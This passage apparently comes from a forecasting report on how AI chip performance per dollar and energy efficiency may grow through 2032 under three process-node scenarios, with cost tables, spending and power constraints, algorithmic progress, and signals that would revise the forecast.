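Each accelerator uses as much power as in 2026, so its speed rises by the same factor as its energy efficiency. The tripling from design needs no extra silicon, but each process step does, because it raises speed by 36% while density rises by only 15% from N3 to N2 and by an assumed 20% at each later step. With three steps, the accelerator needs 1.36³/(1.15 × 1.2 × 1.2) ≈ 1.5 times as much logic area.

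The cost estimates start from the 2027 N3 accelerator described earlier, which costs about $12,400. Memory, packaging and other parts cost the same in every scenario, and sellers keep the same percentage margin. Wafers cost $30,000 on N2, $36,000 on A14 and $45,000 on its successor. Large dies yield 62% on N2, which will be mature by then, and 56% on the other two.

| | On schedule | Two years late | No further shrink |
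|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in operations per joule | 7.5× | 5.5× | 4.1× |
| Energy per operation, compared with 2026 | 13% | 18% | 25% |
| Production cost, compared with 2026 | 1.23× | 1.14× | 1.06× |
| Gain in performance per dollar | 6.1× | 4.9× | 3.8× |
| Annual growth in performance per dollar | 35% | 30% | 25% |

If new nodes arrive on schedule, energy efficiency grows by 40% a year, which matches the historical trend. In all three scenarios, price-performance grows more slowly than its recent rate of 49% a year. In 2032, buyers would get 1.6 times as much performance per dollar in the best case as they would without any nodes after N2. That difference equals a little over a year of progress at the recent rate. Energy efficiency would be 1.85 times as high in the best case, a difference of nearly two years of progress.

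The assumption about design matters more than the one about nodes.

| Gain from design by 2032 | Performance per dollar, nodes on schedule | Performance per dollar, no further shrink |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0× | 1.3× |
| 3× | 6.1× | 3.8× |
| 10× | 20× | 13× |

If Dettmers is right that no important design gains remain, price-performance will grow by only 13% a year, even if every node arrives on time. If all of Dally's tenfold gain arrives by 2032, price-performance will grow by more than 50% a year, even if transistors don't shrink after N2. But design gains and transistor shrinks aren't fully independent. Without new transistors, designers might find it harder to add features, or they might work harder on efficiency.

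Falling margins could have as large an effect as newer process nodes. If sellers' gross margin dropped from 80% to 50%, prices would fall by 60%, and performance per dollar would be 2.5 times as high in any scenario. Cheaper memory would raise it further, since the calculation holds memory at its high 2027 price.

There is perhaps a 50% chance that nodes stay on schedule, a 40% chance that they slip by about two years, and a 10% chance that no useful shrink follows N2. A14 is doing well, but staying on schedule also requires a successor that TSMC has not yet announced.

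### Growth from more chips and better algorithms

So far, higher spending has added more computing power than better chips have. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Better price-performance accounts for a factor of 1.49, which leaves a factor of about 1.7 from higher spending.

Spending can't keep growing at that rate until 2032. The purchases in Epoch AI's data totaled $15.5 billion in the last quarter of 2023, $38.5 billion a year later and $60 billion a year after that. Six more years of growth at 1.7 times a year would bring them to more than $1.3 trillion a quarter. Growth has already slowed, from 2.5 times in 2024 to 1.6 times in 2025.

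The forecast *Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar conclusion for the largest training systems. It estimates that their cost has been multiplying by 2.35 each year. At that rate, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The forecast calls the first figure borderline plausible and the second unlikely unless AI becomes much more capable by then. Once budgets stop growing, a developer can get more computation only from better price-performance or longer training runs.

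Electricity may limit growth before money does. The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. In autumn 2026 SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expected 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027. It was less sure about 2028, because a long freeze on permits in Texas had become the biggest risk to American construction. If power is the limit, energy per operation matters more than price, and finer processes matter more because they reduce that energy.

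If spending grows by 25% a year from 2026 to 2032, it will reach 3.8 times its starting level. Annual purchases of computing power would then grow about 23-fold if new nodes arrive on schedule and 15-fold if transistors stop shrinking. Both are far below the 244-fold increase that growth of 2.5 times a year would produce. Most of the slowdown in this example comes from slower growth in spending, even if transistors stop shrinking.

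Better algorithms have cut the cost of a given result even faster. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Dividing out hardware gains of 49% a year leaves an annual factor of roughly 3.4 to 6.7 for better models, better software and price competition. At that rate, three to five months of progress would make up for the 1.6-fold difference between the best and worst node scenarios.

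That comparison somewhat overstates algorithmic progress. The price of matching an old result can fall quickly while the newest results remain expensive, and some of the fall comes from sellers accepting lower margins. Researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms, so slower hardware would slow them down too. Even so, a delayed node is unlikely to determine the pace of AI before 2032.

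### Observations that should change the forecast

- **A14's dates.** If volume production slips by a year or more from 2028, the late scenario becomes more likely, unless customers' schedules caused the delay.
- **A14's successor.** Volume production in 2031 would require a process already in development, and customers need years to design for it. If TSMC's roadmap for spring 2028 has no such process, accelerators in 2032 will probably be at most two steps beyond N3.
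- **Power savings.** A process that saves only about 14% of power at the same speed counts as half a step. If A14's successor promises less than that, the no-shrink scenario becomes a better guide, whatever the node's name.
- **The next generation's price-performance.** The GB300 scores 2.33 on Epoch AI's scale. A chip that reaches high volume two years later needs about 5.2 to stay on the 49% trend. A score of 4.2 would match the growth rate in the first scenario, and 3.6 the rate in the third.
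- **Formats below 4 bits.** If leading developers train large models with 2-bit or 3-bit numbers and lose little accuracy, the gain from design should be higher in every scenario. If they stay at 4 bits through two more generations of chips, it should be lower.
- **Prices and margins.** If Nvidia cuts prices while production costs stay the same, performance per dollar jumps but the technology hasn't improved. Operations per joule is then the safer measure for choosing between scenarios.
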